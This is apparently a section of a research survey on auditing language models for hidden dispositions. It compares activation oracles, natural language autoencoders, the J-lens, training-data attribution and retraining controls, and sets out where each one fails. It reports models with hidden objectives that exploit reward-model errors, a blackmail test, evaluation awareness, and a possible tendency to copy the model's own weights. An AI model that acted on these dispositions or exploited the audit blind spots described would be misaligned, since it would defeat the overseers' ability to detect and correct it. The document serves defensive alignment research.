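Models trained to keep a word secret, like the taboo models in the ADL experiment, provide a fair test of an activation oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the model never writes its secret word, so a correct answer can only come from the activations. Success on other tasks is harder to interpret because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls a text-inversion confound. In that case, the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the conversation.

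An oracle can also fail on one topic while working well on others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses secret-word models to study such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles. If the hidden disposition falls into a blind spot, the oracle's failure to report it is not evidence that the suspect model lacks it.

An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores up or down by 10%. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. These oracles had received only basic training, which probably made both problems worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026)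 describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the two options reversed in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

### Descriptions without a question

A question about hidden goals invites an oracle to invent one. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this because the auditor asks nothing. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

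‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

so a description earns a better score when it preserves more of the activation. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, which don't exist for most activations.

Both models begin as copies of the suspect. The verbaliser initially produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on summaries of text that Claude had written. The reconstructions then accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is evidence that the two models had not developed a private code that only looks like English.

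In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave an auditing agent an NLA and the model from the hidden-objective game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helped, but the success rate was still low. An auditor who ran ten such investigations would get one or two correct reports on average, with no answer key to identify them.

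The choice of layer also helped. The researchers trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the text. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about a model's reasoning may be wrong just as often as claims about the text, but researchers can't check them against a transcript.

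An NLA can also miss what a model states openly. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in one. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right next to the model's remarks produced descriptions that didn't mention a test.

Sampling is hard to avoid because NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, which is about the practical limit.

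The J-lens needs far fewer resources than an NLA and may be nearly as useful. Gurnee and colleagues had an auditing agent assess 18 claims about six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts. On one of the others, the NLA had described the model as treating an English-speaking user as Russian from the start of the prompt, but the J-lens listed no Russian words at those positions. The comparison favoured the NLA because the correct answers came from earlier NLA findings.

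### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for text that might have taught the disposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their agents a tool for searching the hidden-objective model's training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents about reward models, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with access to everything tended to assume that misalignment came from post-training, so they looked mainly there. Those limited to pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

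Faulty training data is much easier to find with a specific hypothesis about what is wrong with it. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who wrote about drinking vodka late at night got an answer in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. A comparison with an earlier model might have shown the change, but it would not have led to the faulty examples so directly.

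Training-data attribution tries to find the source without a lead. Barez and colleagues describe several families of methods in their survey. OLMoTrace looks for training passages that match stretches of an answer word for word, so it can miss a document that taught the same attitude in different words. Other methods estimate how much a document influenced an answer through its effect on the weights. One of these, TracIn, adds up the following quantity over saved checkpoints:

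influence of document z on answer x ≈ Σ η (∇L(z) · ∇L(x))

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The product is positive if a training step on the document would also have made the answer more probable.

Computing a document's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the study by Tice and colleagues, scoring all the pretraining text at a single checkpoint would therefore take on the order of 20,000 GPU hours. An auditor would normally have to narrow down the documents before scoring them.

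Influence scores are also less useful when many training documents each contribute a little to the behavior. Suppose that 100,000 stories about ruthless machines each raise the log-probability of a harmful answer by 0.00002. Together they raise it by 2, which makes the answer about seven times as likely, but no single story stands out. Adding up the scores by subject could reveal the effect if the auditor chooses the right subject. All these scores are computed for a particular answer, so attribution can't begin until the model has produced one or the auditor has written one to test.

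### Retraining without the suspected data

Retraining is the most direct test of whether certain data caused a disposition. The developer trains a second model in the same way but with the suspected documents replaced by others, then compares how the two models behave. Tice and colleagues did this for text about AI when they pretrained their twin models. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead trained their controls on unchanged prompts, which isolates the effect of the answers.

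The compute needed depends on when the suspected data entered training. If they appeared only in the last billion tokens, the developer can repeat training from the checkpoint just before those tokens. At the rate of the pretraining study, this would take roughly 36 GPU hours, plus post-training. If the data were spread throughout pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the whole run.

One retrained model may not be conclusive, because training runs also differ by chance. Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Retraining can also miss a real cause if two sets of documents are each enough to teach the disposition, because removing either one alone changes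 nothing.

### A pretrained disposition that nobody has seen

Finding a disposition that dates from pretraining and has never appeared in the suspect's behaviour is a demanding test for all these methods.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect model | Could it find such a disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent attribution | A feature dictionary, and good and bad answers to the same prompts | No, because there is no bad answer to start from |
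| Jacobian lens | A sample of general text | Possibly, if the disposition is active on the prompts used and single words can express it |
| Activation oracle | A trained oracle | Possibly, if the auditor asks the right question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two more models and costly training | Possibly, if the auditor reads the right layer and tokens |
| Training-data search | The training data and a suspicion | It could find a likely source, but not show that the model learned from it |
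| Retrained control | The data, the training code, computing power and a test of behaviour | Only after another method has suggested what to remove and what to test |

Only methods that read activations could plausibly discover the disposition, and only if it leaves some trace in the activations on the text the auditor uses. The hidden-objective model was a favourable case because later training had taught it to act on most of its planted beliefs, so its objective may have been active in most conversations. A disposition learned in pretraining and not reinforced later could leave a much fainter trace. A disposition that concerns a rare opportunity, such as a chance to copy the model's own weights, may not be active at all during an unrelated task such as writing a recipe.

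The auditor can make a trace more likely by giving the model such opportunities and reading its activations as it responds, even if it responds well. In the blackmail experiment, the auditors also removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. This exposed conduct they had not seen in ordinary runs, but they had to think of blackmail first, and the result does not show whether the tendency came from pretraining. Once an intervention has produced a few bad answers, the auditor can look for prompts that produce them without the intervention, and can also use latent attribution.

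None of these tests used a disposition that came only from pretraining. The models that Tice and colleagues released would make such a test possible. A researcher could read the activations of the four post-trained versions on ordinary prompts, without knowing which data each was trained on, and try to pick out the one trained on text about well-behaved AI systems. That model still behaved much better than the ordinary one after post-training, so there is a known difference to find.
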